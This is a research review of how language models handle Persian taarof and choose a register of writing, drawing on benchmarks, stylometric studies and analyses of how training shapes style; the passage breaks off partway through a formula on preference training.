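At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver tells his passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreign visitor might thank him warmly and get out. An Iranian would take the offer as a courtesy and answer something like "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service." *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this exchange to introduce taarof, or Persian ritual politeness. The visitor uses polite words but mistakes a ritual offer for a real one.

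Taarof also affects vocabulary. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *TAʿĀROF* explains that speakers can replace the plain verb for "give" with one meaning "offer" when they are giving, and with one meaning "do a mercy" when they are receiving. They may also call themselves *banda*, "bondsman". Many taarof phrases are fixed. *How Ta'ārof works* (Ghaderi, 2025) lists 30, including one that plays down a gift or service by telling the recipient that it is worth nothing and already theirs.

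A learner can memorise such phrases, and knowing them is pragmalinguistic knowledge. Knowing when to refuse is sociopragmatic knowledge, which is much harder to learn because it depends on rank, the setting and how often the other person has already offered. Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that genuine offers are often hard to tell from ritual ones, and that people who decline a generous gesture are often told "please don't do taʿārof".

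### Two cups of tea and coffee

Sadr and colleagues built a test called TaarofBench from 450 short role-play scenarios. Each scenario gives a place in Iran, two roles, some background and a line of speech, and the model writes the reply. The researchers took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources. They wrote 150 of the scenarios themselves, had GPT-4 write two variations on each, and asked five native speakers to review them all. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place.

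Situations that call for a polite refusal can look much like those that don't. In one scenario, a boss gets up to pour some coffee and offers an employee some, which the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who should accept because declining could seem disrespectful. A model that has only learned that Iranians refuse drinks would get the second scenario wrong.

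Taarof sometimes requires accepting an offer. In one scenario, a house party guest has turned down chocolate several times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should now take a piece out of respect. One non-Iranian participant refused again, answering, "Excuse me? I said no!"

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small open model Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native speakers of Persian, 11 heritage speakers (who typically grow up with the language at home in another country) and 11 non-Iranians. The table gives the share of replies that met the expectation.

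| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. Their high scores in the right-hand column are little evidence that they know taarof, because someone who had never heard of it would get most of those scenarios right. When taarof is out of place, the ordinary reply, such as accepting the tea, is usually correct.

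Llama 3's replies were generally polite but often failed to follow taarof. A program that classifies text by politeness rated 84.5% of its replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the expectation when the situation called for taarof. For example, when a fellow student praised its handwriting, Llama 3 said thank you and added that it had been practising a lot, whereas an Iranian student would have played down the compliment.

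Some correct replies may also have been right for the wrong reason. The researchers made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in one character's gender. GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude showed a similar difference. In one restaurant scenario, GPT-4o insisted on paying because it was customary for the man to cover the meal. Taarof requires the speaker to insist whether they are a man or a woman. Several non-Iranian participants reasoned the same way as GPT-4o. Such replies count as successes, so the scores somewhat overstate how much the models and the non-Iranians knew about taarof.

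### The same scenarios in Persian

When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, every model did better where taarof was expected. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The gains were 33.1 points for GPT-4o, 25.2 for Claude, 12.8 for Llama 3 and 11.0 for Dorna.

Translating a prompt adds no information about etiquette, so the models must already have learned something about taarof that they weren't using in English, even though the English prompts said that the scene was in Iran. Removing the words "in Iran" made hardly any difference to the three larger models' scores, but lowered Llama 3's by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. For the larger models, then, the language of the prompt was a much stronger cue than the stated country. Francine similarly switched to French norms whenever she spoke French, although she was aware of it.

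The models may also have improved without getting better at judging when taarof is appropriate. Much of taarof consists of set phrases, so a model could meet many of the expectations just by writing what people usually write in Persian. It might then refuse the chief executive's tea as readily as the boss's coffee. Better scores where taarof is expected can't rule this out, because a model that used taarof more readily everywhere would also score better there. The scores do show that the larger models could write suitable replies much more often in Persian than in English.

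Llama 3's score where taarof was expected also rose, from 37.2% to 57.6%, when the prompt included 12 examples, one for each topic in the test (gifts, compliments, payment and so on). Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign of latent knowledge, and it probably is in part, since 12 examples are very few compared with the billions of words a model learns from. But the examples also supply information, because a model that sees someone make light of one compliment can do the same with the next, even if it didn't know the custom before. The Persian prompts are therefore better evidence of unused knowledge than the examples.

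None of these prompts simply told the model to use taarof. That would have been the most direct test for a production gap.

### Training Llama 3

The researchers then trained Llama 3 on 532 labelled replies, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They kept back 105 scenarios for testing, none of which was a variation on a training scenario. Taarof was expected in 78 of these and out of place in 27.

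Before training, Llama 3 met the expectation in 29 of the 78 scenarios and 17 of the 27. With SFT, it met the expectation in 46 (59.0%) of the 78 and 21 of the 27. With DPO, it did so in 62 (79.5%) of the 78 and 19 of the 27.

The replies show the change. At a cinema snack counter, a friend offers to pay because the other person paid last time. The model answered, "Ah, thank you, bruv. I'll get the drinks then" before SFT and "No, no, it's my turn this time" after it.

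Given 12 examples in the prompt, the untrained model came within about one scenario of the SFT model's result where taarof was expected. The SFT model also seems to have memorised a good deal of its training data, since it met the expectation in 95% of the training scenarios but only 64% of the test scenarios. The DPO model scored 74% on the training scenarios and 77% on the test. But SFT made ten passes through the data and DPO only three, and they used different software, so the experiment can't show which method is better in general.

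Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses taarof at the right times. A model that performed taarof perfectly in every scenario, including those where it was inappropriate, would get 78 out of 105, or 74%. The DPO model scored only slightly higher, at 77%, even though it also refrained from taarof in most of the scenarios where it should have.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) take into account both the scenarios that call for taarof and those that don't. Here the hit rate, H, is the share of replies that met the expectation in scenarios that call for taarof. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of replies that failed in the other scenarios, assuming that those replies contained taarof.

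| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | .82 | .09 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Heritage speakers | .60 | .13 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Non-Iranians | .42 | .18 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3, training scenarios | .39 | .13 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3, test scenarios | .37 | .37 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| After SFT, test scenarios | .59 | .22 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| After DPO, test scenarios | .79 | .30 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

Native speakers were about three times as sensitive as non-Iranians, and their criterion was closer to zero. So the non-Iranians had both a knowledge gap and a calibration gap. The five untrained models had both gaps too. Given the ranges of their scores, each must have had a d′ between about 0.3 and 1.3 and a c between about 0.5 and 0.9, which means they could tell the two kinds of scenario apart somewhat but used taarof too rarely.

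After DPO, Llama 3 was about as sensitive as the heritage speakers but more inclined to use taarof. DPO probably did more than lower the model's threshold for using it. Suppose that the model's real sensitivity before training was 0.8, as on the training scenarios. Lowering the threshold until the model met the expectation in 79.5% of the scenarios that call for taarof would have left it with about 14 correct replies out of the other 27, but it gave 19.

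The evidence supports only "probably", because 27 scenarios are very few. The two rows for untrained Llama 3 describe the same model on different scenarios, and its sensitivity is 0.8 in one and zero in the other. Even if the test scenarios were all independent, each d′ from the test would have a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. They aren't independent, because they come in threes, and the 27 are variations on about nine ideas. If Llama 3 had got one more of those nine right in all three versions, its d′ before training would have been 0.3 instead of zero. The difference between SFT and DPO is well within the margin of error.

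The calculation also assumes that every failed reply reflects a wrong choice about whether to use taarof, which may be wrong. Where taarof is out of place, a reply can fail without containing any, perhaps because it is curt or off the point. Where taarof is called for, a model may attempt it badly, and the calculation counts that as a miss, as if the model had never tried. Training that only taught a model how to word a refusal would then raise H and leave F unchanged, which would look like an increase in sensitivity. An apparent improvement in knowing when to use taarof could therefore partly be an improvement in producing it. A tester could check by having people mark separately whether each reply attempts taarof and whether it succeeds.

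Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Llama 3 responded as expected in 41.7% of all the scenarios that call for taarof, but in only 39.4% of those used for training and 37.2% of those kept for testing. The overall rate should fall between the other two, so the figures presumably come from separate runs. DeepSeek's reported accuracy over all 450 scenarios, 56.2%, is about three points higher than it should be given its separate scores on scenarios that call for taarof and those that don't. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main comparison with native speakers, but they are as large as some of the differences between models.

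### Would more Persian text help?

Dorna, which had extra Persian training, scored 40.7% where taarof was expected, slightly below the 41.7% of the Llama 3 model it was made from. This result seems to conflict with the suggestion in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) that models do badly on TaarofBench because most of their training data comes from other languages. The paper also considers the benchmark too narrow to measure cultural knowledge in general.

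A later study, *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026), found something similar and allows a second calculation. It uses pairs of scenes about 81 Iranian customs and superstitions, including taarof. In one pair, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering, and everyone younger either stands up or greets her warmly while staying seated. The model has to say whether the people followed Persian tradition.

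Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the correct scenes and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, the same model after further training on Persian text, accepted 91% and rejected only 30%. Dorna2 could distinguish correct scenes from violations nearly as well as before, but had become much readier to say yes: d′ fell only from 0.94 to 0.82, while c went from +0.14 to −0.93. Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude instead that the extra training made the model less discerning. They suggest that Dorna2 accepts more scenes because Persian texts mostly mention traditions with approval, which is plausible but untested. The model might also simply prefer the word "yes", much as Dong and colleagues found that some models preferred "No". Asking whether the people broke with tradition would show which explanation is right.

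The study's own measure of bias, the acceptance rate minus the rejection rate, doesn't capture this distinction. It is almost the same for Qwen2 7B (65 points) and Gemma 3 12B (61 points), both of which accepted most violations. But Gemma's d′ is 0.9, while Qwen2's is about 0.1. A higher threshold would help Gemma, but it would only make Qwen2 reject more correct and incorrect behaviour alike.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues also found that seven models averaged 77% on factual questions about Iranian culture but 55% on questions that applied such knowledge to a situation. They interpret the difference as a gap between knowing a custom and knowing when it applies. The two sets of questions weren't matched for difficulty, though. One question of the second kind was why a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, and the answer is that traditional medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. A model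 that gets this wrong may not know that classification.

### GPT-4 as author and judge

GPT-4 wrote two-thirds of TaarofBench's scenarios and some of the replies used for training, and it also judged whether each test reply met the expectation. The training may therefore have taught Llama 3 to write replies that GPT-4 marks as correct, which aren't necessarily what Iranians would say.

For each scenario, Sadr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the expected behaviour, so it could judge the reply against that description without knowing the custom. They also checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 47. This supports the large differences, such as the one between 37% and 79%. But if GPT-4 is wrong about 6% of the time, it would misjudge one or two of the 27 scenarios where taarof is out of place. SFT and DPO differed by only two of those scenarios, so that gap could come from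 judging errors.

Checking a reply against a single expectation also misses much of what makes it appropriate. In another version of the cinema scene, the DPO model insisted on paying for the popcorn because "You're a guest in our home". The reply counted as a success because the model was right to insist, even though the two friends were in a cinema, not a home. Native speakers reviewed the scenarios, but some are still odd, such as one in which a professor in Iran invites students to a Thanksgiving dinner.

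*Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) tested GPT-4 on a pattern in everyday Persian speech that conveys respect and closeness together. GPT-4 produced the part that marks respect but left out the part that adds closeness. If it has the same preference when judging replies, it might not notice when a reply between friends is too stiff. Native speakers could settle this by rating replies from the trained and untrained models without knowing which model wrote each one.

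### Newer models

All five models in the test date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with their successors, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites the original scores as evidence about frontier models. The closest thing to an update is *TARAZ* (2026), which tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, on short-answer questions about Iranian culture. A model could answer such questions well and still take a taxi driver's polite refusal of payment literally. GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o when choosing between "the" and "a", so it might well do better at taarof too, but we can't tell by how much from the 2024 scores.

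## Which register do models fall into when none is specified?

The prompts in TaarofBench describe the place, the people and the remark the model has to answer. Most requests to an assistant give much less context. Someone who types "Write something about vaccine misinformation" hasn't said whether a friend, a newspaper editor or a lecturer will read it, but the model still has to write in some register. To find out which one, researchers need a way to measure the register of a whole text.

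### Sixty-seven counts and six scales

Biber published the usual method, multidimensional analysis, in 1988. A program labels the words in a text and counts 67 features, usually as rates per 1,000 words. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) gives examples such as average word length, past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, passives, and "downtoners" like "barely" and "slightly".

The next step is to find features that occur together. Texts with many past-tense verbs also tend to have many third-person pronouns, because both are common in stories and rare in legal contracts. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, uses the correlations between all the features to find a few underlying scales, or dimensions, that account for much of the variation. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that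 every feature has a loading on each dimension. Loadings have the same sign for features that tend to appear in the same texts and opposite signs for features that tend to exclude each other.

Biber found six dimensions in texts from 23 registers. The statistics only group the features, so researchers have to name each dimension by working out what its features do for a speaker or writer. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list the two ends of each one:

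| Dimension | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation ("over there", "later") | Explicit ("the form that the court issued on 2 March") |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated while speaking | Integrated in advance |

A text's position on a dimension is a weighted sum:

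score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆₇z₆₇

Here z is how many standard deviations the text's rate for a feature is above or below average, and w is the feature's weight on that dimension. Suppose the first dimension had only two features, first-person pronouns (weight 0.7) and nouns (weight −0.8). A chatty email with pronouns two standard deviations above average and nouns one below would score 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2, towards the involved end. A court application with pronouns one below and nouns 1.5 above would score −0.7 − 1.2 = −1.9, towards the informational end.

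### Continuing a text that someone else began

One way to use these measures is to have a model continue a human text and compare the result with what the person wrote next. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), using 12,000 English texts that included academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs and film scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. Four of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained as assistants, and the other two were the base versions of Llama 3.

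GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences about a wrestler has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") as people did. It used about half as many passives that don't say who did the action. The tuned Llama models also overused participial clauses and nominalisations. The base models stayed much closer to human rates, and the larger model in each family wrote no more like a human than the smaller one.

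Some of the words GPT-4o overused also belonged to the wrong register. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but stand out in a news report or an academic article.

Milička and colleagues used the same design with 16 models, on British English and Czech texts. They also checked how much the human writers' style changed between the first and second parts of a text. On the first dimension, the second parts of the English texts averaged 1.5 points more informational than the first parts, so a model that matched the opening exactly would still have differed from the writer. They therefore measured each model's shift against this human variation.

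In English, most models made texts more informational (dimension 1), more explicit (dimension 3) and less abstract (dimension 5). They did worst on dimension 3, but reproduced narrative style and on-the-spot elaboration fairly well. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall, with an average shift about as small as that between the two human-written parts. An old base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on dimension 3.

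Base models usually have an advantage, but not always. GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which simply continues a text, did very well at one randomness setting and second-worst of all at another. It isn't a true base model, since OpenAI had already trained it on human feedback. When Milička and colleagues replaced its standing instructions, a short request to continue the text, with the long ones OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its English style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short request.

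The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from the human texts as the worst models were in English. Most models made Czech texts more factual and addressed the reader less. No base model worked properly in Czech, so the comparison between base and tuned models covers only English.

The tuned models in these tests have just read 500 words of the register they should use, so one that drifts from its source doesn't lack information about what the user wants. The base versions of Llama show that a model can learn to continue many registers before anyone trains it as an assistant. Later training evidently changes what the model writes.

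### Working from a description

Users tend to describe what they need and rarely supply 500 words in the register they want, so the model has to work out how the text should sound. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue that asking a model to continue a text mainly tests whether it can extend patterns already on the page. They therefore gave models only a description of the situation.

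They tested seven open, instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The five registers were everyday conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories from an online forum and BBC news. The prompt for a conversation gave details such as the speakers' location, relationship, ages and topic. The prompt for a news article gave a one-sentence summary.

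Nieth and colleagues then compared 600 texts by each model with 600 human texts in the same register. They treated each text's 67 rates as a point in space and measured how differently the two sets of points were spread:

distance = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 × average k(human, model)

The function k gives the similarity of two texts, from 1 if their rates are identical to nearly 0 if they are far apart. If a model's texts vary in the same way as people's, the three averages almost cancel out and the distance is close to zero. Two samples of human texts were at most about 0.0025 apart in nearly all comparisons. Every model's distance from the human texts was greater than this in every register.

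Conversation was the hardest register, with distances many times larger than for wikiHow instructions. All seven models wrote conversations that were less involved than real ones. They also used more "pied piping", such as "the person to whom I spoke", where most people talking to a friend would say "the person I spoke to". These results are much better evidence than Patreucha's emails that models are worst at casual writing.

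But part of the distance may come from the task. The prompts asked for "a conversation", and the human texts were transcripts of recorded speech. A person given the same prompt would probably write tidy dialogue, as in a play, rather than imitate how people interrupt and repeat themselves. The researchers didn't test this with people. They also started each model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is an unlikely way to begin a chat between friends. However, changing the prompt's order, tone and phrasing barely affected the ranking of the models.

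The prompts also specified the kind of text, for example by casting the model as the author of a wikiHow article or a writer for a British newspaper. The model had to work out which features suit a news article, for instance, but not whether to write one. The experiment therefore tests the choice of register more than a continuation does, but less than an ordinary request that leaves the genre open.

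The researchers also tried adding to the prompt up to three human texts from the same register, on other topics. This usually helped only a little, and no model came within the human range. Llama 3.1 8B did come much closer to human stories and news with examples, but for conversation even that model did better with one example than with two or three.

If the models had simply chosen the wrong register, examples of the right one should have helped more. The small effect suggests a production gap as well, since the models couldn't reproduce a register they had been shown. However, a strong default that three examples can't override would produce much the same result. The result is also compatible with the experiment in which Kialy and colleagues made Gemma write casually by changing its internal activity, because that experiment used one overall rating of formality, and a text can sound casual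 while still containing too many nouns.

### What a bare request brings out

When a prompt gives little more than a topic and a genre, models often write like an encyclopedia. In November 2023, Dentella and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write essays and encyclopedia entries on the same topics as 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia articles. For the essays, they asked it to "pretend to be a college student". The students' essays were clearly less dense with information than the Wikipedia articles, but both kinds of ChatGPT text were close to Wikipedia in density. Simpler prompts, such as "Write a college argumentative essay", widened the gap between ChatGPT's essays and entries somewhat, but it was still smaller than the gap between the human texts.

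This model is old, but other work describes a similar default. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) cites a survey of 44 studies that found AI text more formal and impersonal than human text. Only 15 of those studies used more than one family of models, so the finding is largely about ChatGPT. Rudnicka and Juzek also gave six newer models the prompts on social issues that other researchers had given to six models in 2024. In the texts about health misinformation, the 2024 models wrote formally, with many abstract nouns, while the newer ones were more direct and used more words such as "because", "not" and "but".

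More direct writing isn't necessarily easier to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in casual chats, programming sessions and essays. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people do, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In chat, most also strung nouns together and left out optional words like "that". Claude Fable 5 used a noun as a verb when it told one user to "calendar it".

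Clark and colleagues translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back to see whether plainer wording was available. The rare combinations and unusual verbs mostly became less frequent. Machine translation tends to replace anyone's unusual wording with something more common, but it changed the Llama models' texts much less, so translation alone doesn't explain the drop. The human comparison for chat is weaker because it uses film subtitles, which aren't much like messages to an assistant.

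These models used to sound like an encyclopedia, but their wording is now closer to the notes colleagues write each other about a subject they already know. It is still dense, which suits a casual chat about as badly as formality does. The problem also varies by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on difficult wording in 19 of 21 comparisons.

### Editing that removes the writer

When a user asks for light editing, the draft already supplies the register, and the model only has to keep it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students had written them as opinion pieces for a local newspaper, where a personal voice is normal. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini,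 Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model.

Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased the share of adjectives by 40% to 87%. The expert comments they were given may have encouraged some rewriting, but when the students revised their own work with the same comments, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. One student had compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the draft, Gemini replaced this with "futuristic fiction" and described "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement".

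Such editing also makes different people's writing more alike. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found this in more than 880,000 texts, and also found that the overall meaning stayed the same. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, found that some edits changed an essay's conclusion. The disagreement may partly reflect how researchers measure meaning. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three older models polished Reddit posts and scientific papers, and 87% of the results scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. An essay that switched from opposing self-driving cars to supporting them might still score highly, because most of its content is the same.

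Models' own writing has also become less varied, at least in news. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions that models wrote from the headline and the first three words. They measured variety with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for species:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text that belongs to grammatical construction i. Two constructions used equally often give an index of 0.69, whereas a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. The journalists' grammatical variety hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, varied their grammar less than either the journalists or models from 2023. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences.

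This comparison mixes age with other differences, because all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were instruction-tuned. The newer ones were also told to write as a professional journalist, while the older ones just continued the text. The loss of variety may therefore come from the tuning or the prompt rather than the models' age. Nieth and colleagues, who tested only tuned models, likewise found less variety than in human writing in four of their five registers, the exception being conversation.

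### Is there one machine style?

Rudnicka and Juzek argue that each model has its own habits, much as each person does. In texts about health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. Gemini 3 Flash used nearly as few, mostly negatives such as "don't". A user who finds one assistant stiff may therefore find another chatty.

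Findings differ on what these habits correlate with. Nieth and colleagues found that models from the same family wrote alike, but in tests by Milička and colleagues, models from the same company usually didn't group together. Rudnicka and Juzek found that the year mattered more than the developer.

Even the best-known habit has an apparent exception. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) counted 1,736 participial clauses in human news texts and an average of 1,116 in the models' versions. But it tested the same older base models that Gude and colleagues used for comparison. The newer, tuned models in Gude and colleagues' study again used more of one kind of participial clause than journalists did, as in "it crashed, killing all on board". So the exception is consistent with the difference between base and tuned models. Models can have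 individual habits and still share a tendency, as people who write for the same newspaper do.

### Unlike people, or unsuitable?

The rates at which people use nouns and pronouns are statistical norms, and a text can depart from them without offending anyone. No study that compared continuations or descriptions had readers judge whether the models' texts suited the occasion. Participants in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment mostly preferred the models' feedback to feedback from other people, although the models hedged more. Nieth and colleagues accept that the texts closest to human ones may not be the most fluent or convincing. Whether a machine should sound human at all is also doubtful, and depends on whose norms apply.

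Still, some of these differences are better evidence of unsuitable writing than others. Using too many participial clauses in every genre is something like a foreign accent, which readers may notice without thinking that the writer has misjudged the situation. Using "to whom" between friends, or half the usual number of pronouns in an opinion piece, is stronger evidence because these choices belong to another register.

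The tuned models often adjusted less between registers than people do, whereas a model with only an accent would adjust as much. The models Nieth and colleagues tested used too many ordinary nouns in conversation, where people use few, and too few in academic introductions, where people use many. A uniform preference for nouns can't explain this, since it would have raised the number in both registers. ChatGPT-3.5 likewise made essays and encyclopedia entries more alike than people do. Only readers can settle whether they mind this flattening, ideally by judging texts for a stated situation without knowing who wrote them.

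## Which training signals push models towards the wrong register?

The base versions of Llama 3 matched human style more closely than the assistants made from them, so much of the problem probably comes from the later training. But that training builds on what the base model learned from web text, which contains far more of some registers than others.

### What the web contains

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large collection of English web text by register, using labels from an automatic classifier. The table gives the approximate amount of text in each register.

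| Register | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Information (wikis, information sites) | 695 |
| Narrative (news, blogs) | 545 |
| Persuasion (advertisements, commercial sites) | 421 |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 416 |
| Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | 306 |
| Instructions | 100 |
| Speech (interviews, speeches) | 32 |
| Songs and poems | 20 |

Speech makes up only about 1% of this text, and most of it is public speech, since private conversations are rarely transcribed and published. That may partly explain why Nieth and colleagues found conversation the hardest register for models. Models can still learn about speech from this text, because 32 billion tokens is more than anyone hears in a lifetime. But the rarity of speech could affect calibration, because a model that learns to predict text gives common registers a higher probability when the prompt doesn't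 point to any in particular.

Myntti and colleagues then trained small, 1.7-billion-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens each. They changed only the registers in the data and tested the models on multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and social situations. A mix of instructions, descriptions and opinion did better on average than unfiltered web text. Adding forum discussions and speech lowered the average. The added text may itself do harm, or it may only have replaced more useful text, since the total amount stayed the same. A model trained only on news was among the worst, so the tests don't simply reward edited prose.

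This controlled comparison shows that the mix of registers in the training data changes what a model can do, but none of the tests measured whether a model's writing suits an occasion. The risk to register is indirect, because a developer who chooses data by such scores has a reason to leave out forums and speech, where people answer each other. The developer wouldn't be able to tell from the scores whether the model had become worse at judging what suits a conversation.

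### The language of obligation

*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' tendency to use fewer expressions of obligation than people, such as "must", "should" and "have to", to formal written text. In stories written from the same 150 prompts, people used these expressions 25.7 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.6 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In replies to online posts that gave advice or judged someone's conduct, people used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models answering the same posts used them between 13 and 34 times.

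Models don't avoid all such expressions equally. These rates, per 10,000 words, are averages over a set of narratives based on news articles and a set of questions and answers:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| can't | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| cannot | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |

One story prompt was about a mother who fears her daughter is turning into a Disney princess. In the human version, a character cries, "I have to! I have to, for my own safety!" GPT-4o wrote, "we really need to talk about these proposals", which sounds more like something said at the start of a meeting.

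Hart and colleagues infer that models have learned the style of formal text, where "cannot" and "must" are common. The models use these words at rates within or below the range for books published over the past century. The gap also appears across models from seven organisations, but these models probably learned from similar text.

Neither point singles out pretraining, because developers also tune all these models to be polite and measured, and a model that has learned not to tell users what to do would avoid "you should" too. Hart and colleagues accept that such training probably matters. Some of their figures also fit their explanation badly. In the stories, GPT-4o and Claude used "must" and "need to" less than people did, not more. And if models had simply learned the habits of books, they should come closest to people on expressions that have become more common in books since 1960.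 Across the study's seven positive expressions, there was a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

A better test would be to give the same prompts to base models and to the assistants made from them. If the base models used "have to" as often as people do, later training would be the more likely cause.

### One voice for many requests

Supervised fine-tuning can change how readily a model uses a register without removing any of its knowledge. Suppose a developer collects 20,000 example replies. In 19,000 of them, an assistant explains something in complete, courteous sentences, and in the other 1,000 it replies casually because the prompt calls for that. The model predicts these replies best if it learns which prompts call for which manner, but when a prompt is unclear, a courteous reply is more likely to match the examples.

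A casual reply fits one example in 20, so the ratio inside the logarithm in the formula for the best criterion is 19. If the prompts give only weak cues (a d′ of 1.03), the best criterion is ln(19) ÷ 1.03, or 2.86, and the model would write casually in only about 1% of the situations that call for it. With strong cues (a d′ of 3), the best criterion falls to 0.98 and that share rises to about 70%. The same training can therefore produce a model that chats with a plainly chatty user but falls back on the assistant's voice after a bare request.

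How services generate text can strengthen the habit. Many make a model's output less random by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. If a model would open in the assistant's voice 80% of the time and casually 20% of the time, squaring and rescaling changes this to 94% and 6%.

When existing models write some of the example replies, a new model that imitates those replies may also learn the voice along with the facts.

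Direct evidence about this stage is thin, because most studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, which has usually had preference training as well. Sui (2026) made this comparison across 28 models in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, using stories from the *New Yorker* and from writing workshops. Each model read the story so far and wrote the next sentence. Sui then measured how surprising that sentence and the author's own were, given the model's predictions. The author's sentences were roughly two to four times as surprising, and the gap was wider for tuned models than for their base versions. A model's own sentences naturally score as less surprising, but measures that allow for this also showed a gap. Tuning evidently makes models write more predictable sentences, but a predictable sentence can still be in the right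 register, and the comparison can't show which stage of tuning is responsible.

Fine-tuning pushes models towards the wrong register when the register of the training examples hardly varies with the situation. By contrast, fine-tuning Llama 3 on a few hundred examples, some calling for taarof (Persian ritual politeness) and some not, improved its replies in both kinds of situation.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

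A rater who compares two replies typically sees only one exchange, so a reply with "Great question!" can win even if the phrase would irritate the same person after many conversations.

In an invented example, raters prefer a warm opening 75% of the time in emotional conversations and 45% of the time in factual ones. The data contains equal numbers of each, so raters prefer it in 60% of all comparisons. A reward model that detects warmth but not the type of conversation will learn to score every warm reply ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher.

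If training with this reward model runs to its theoretical optimum, the odds of a warm opening change like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(lead ÷ β)

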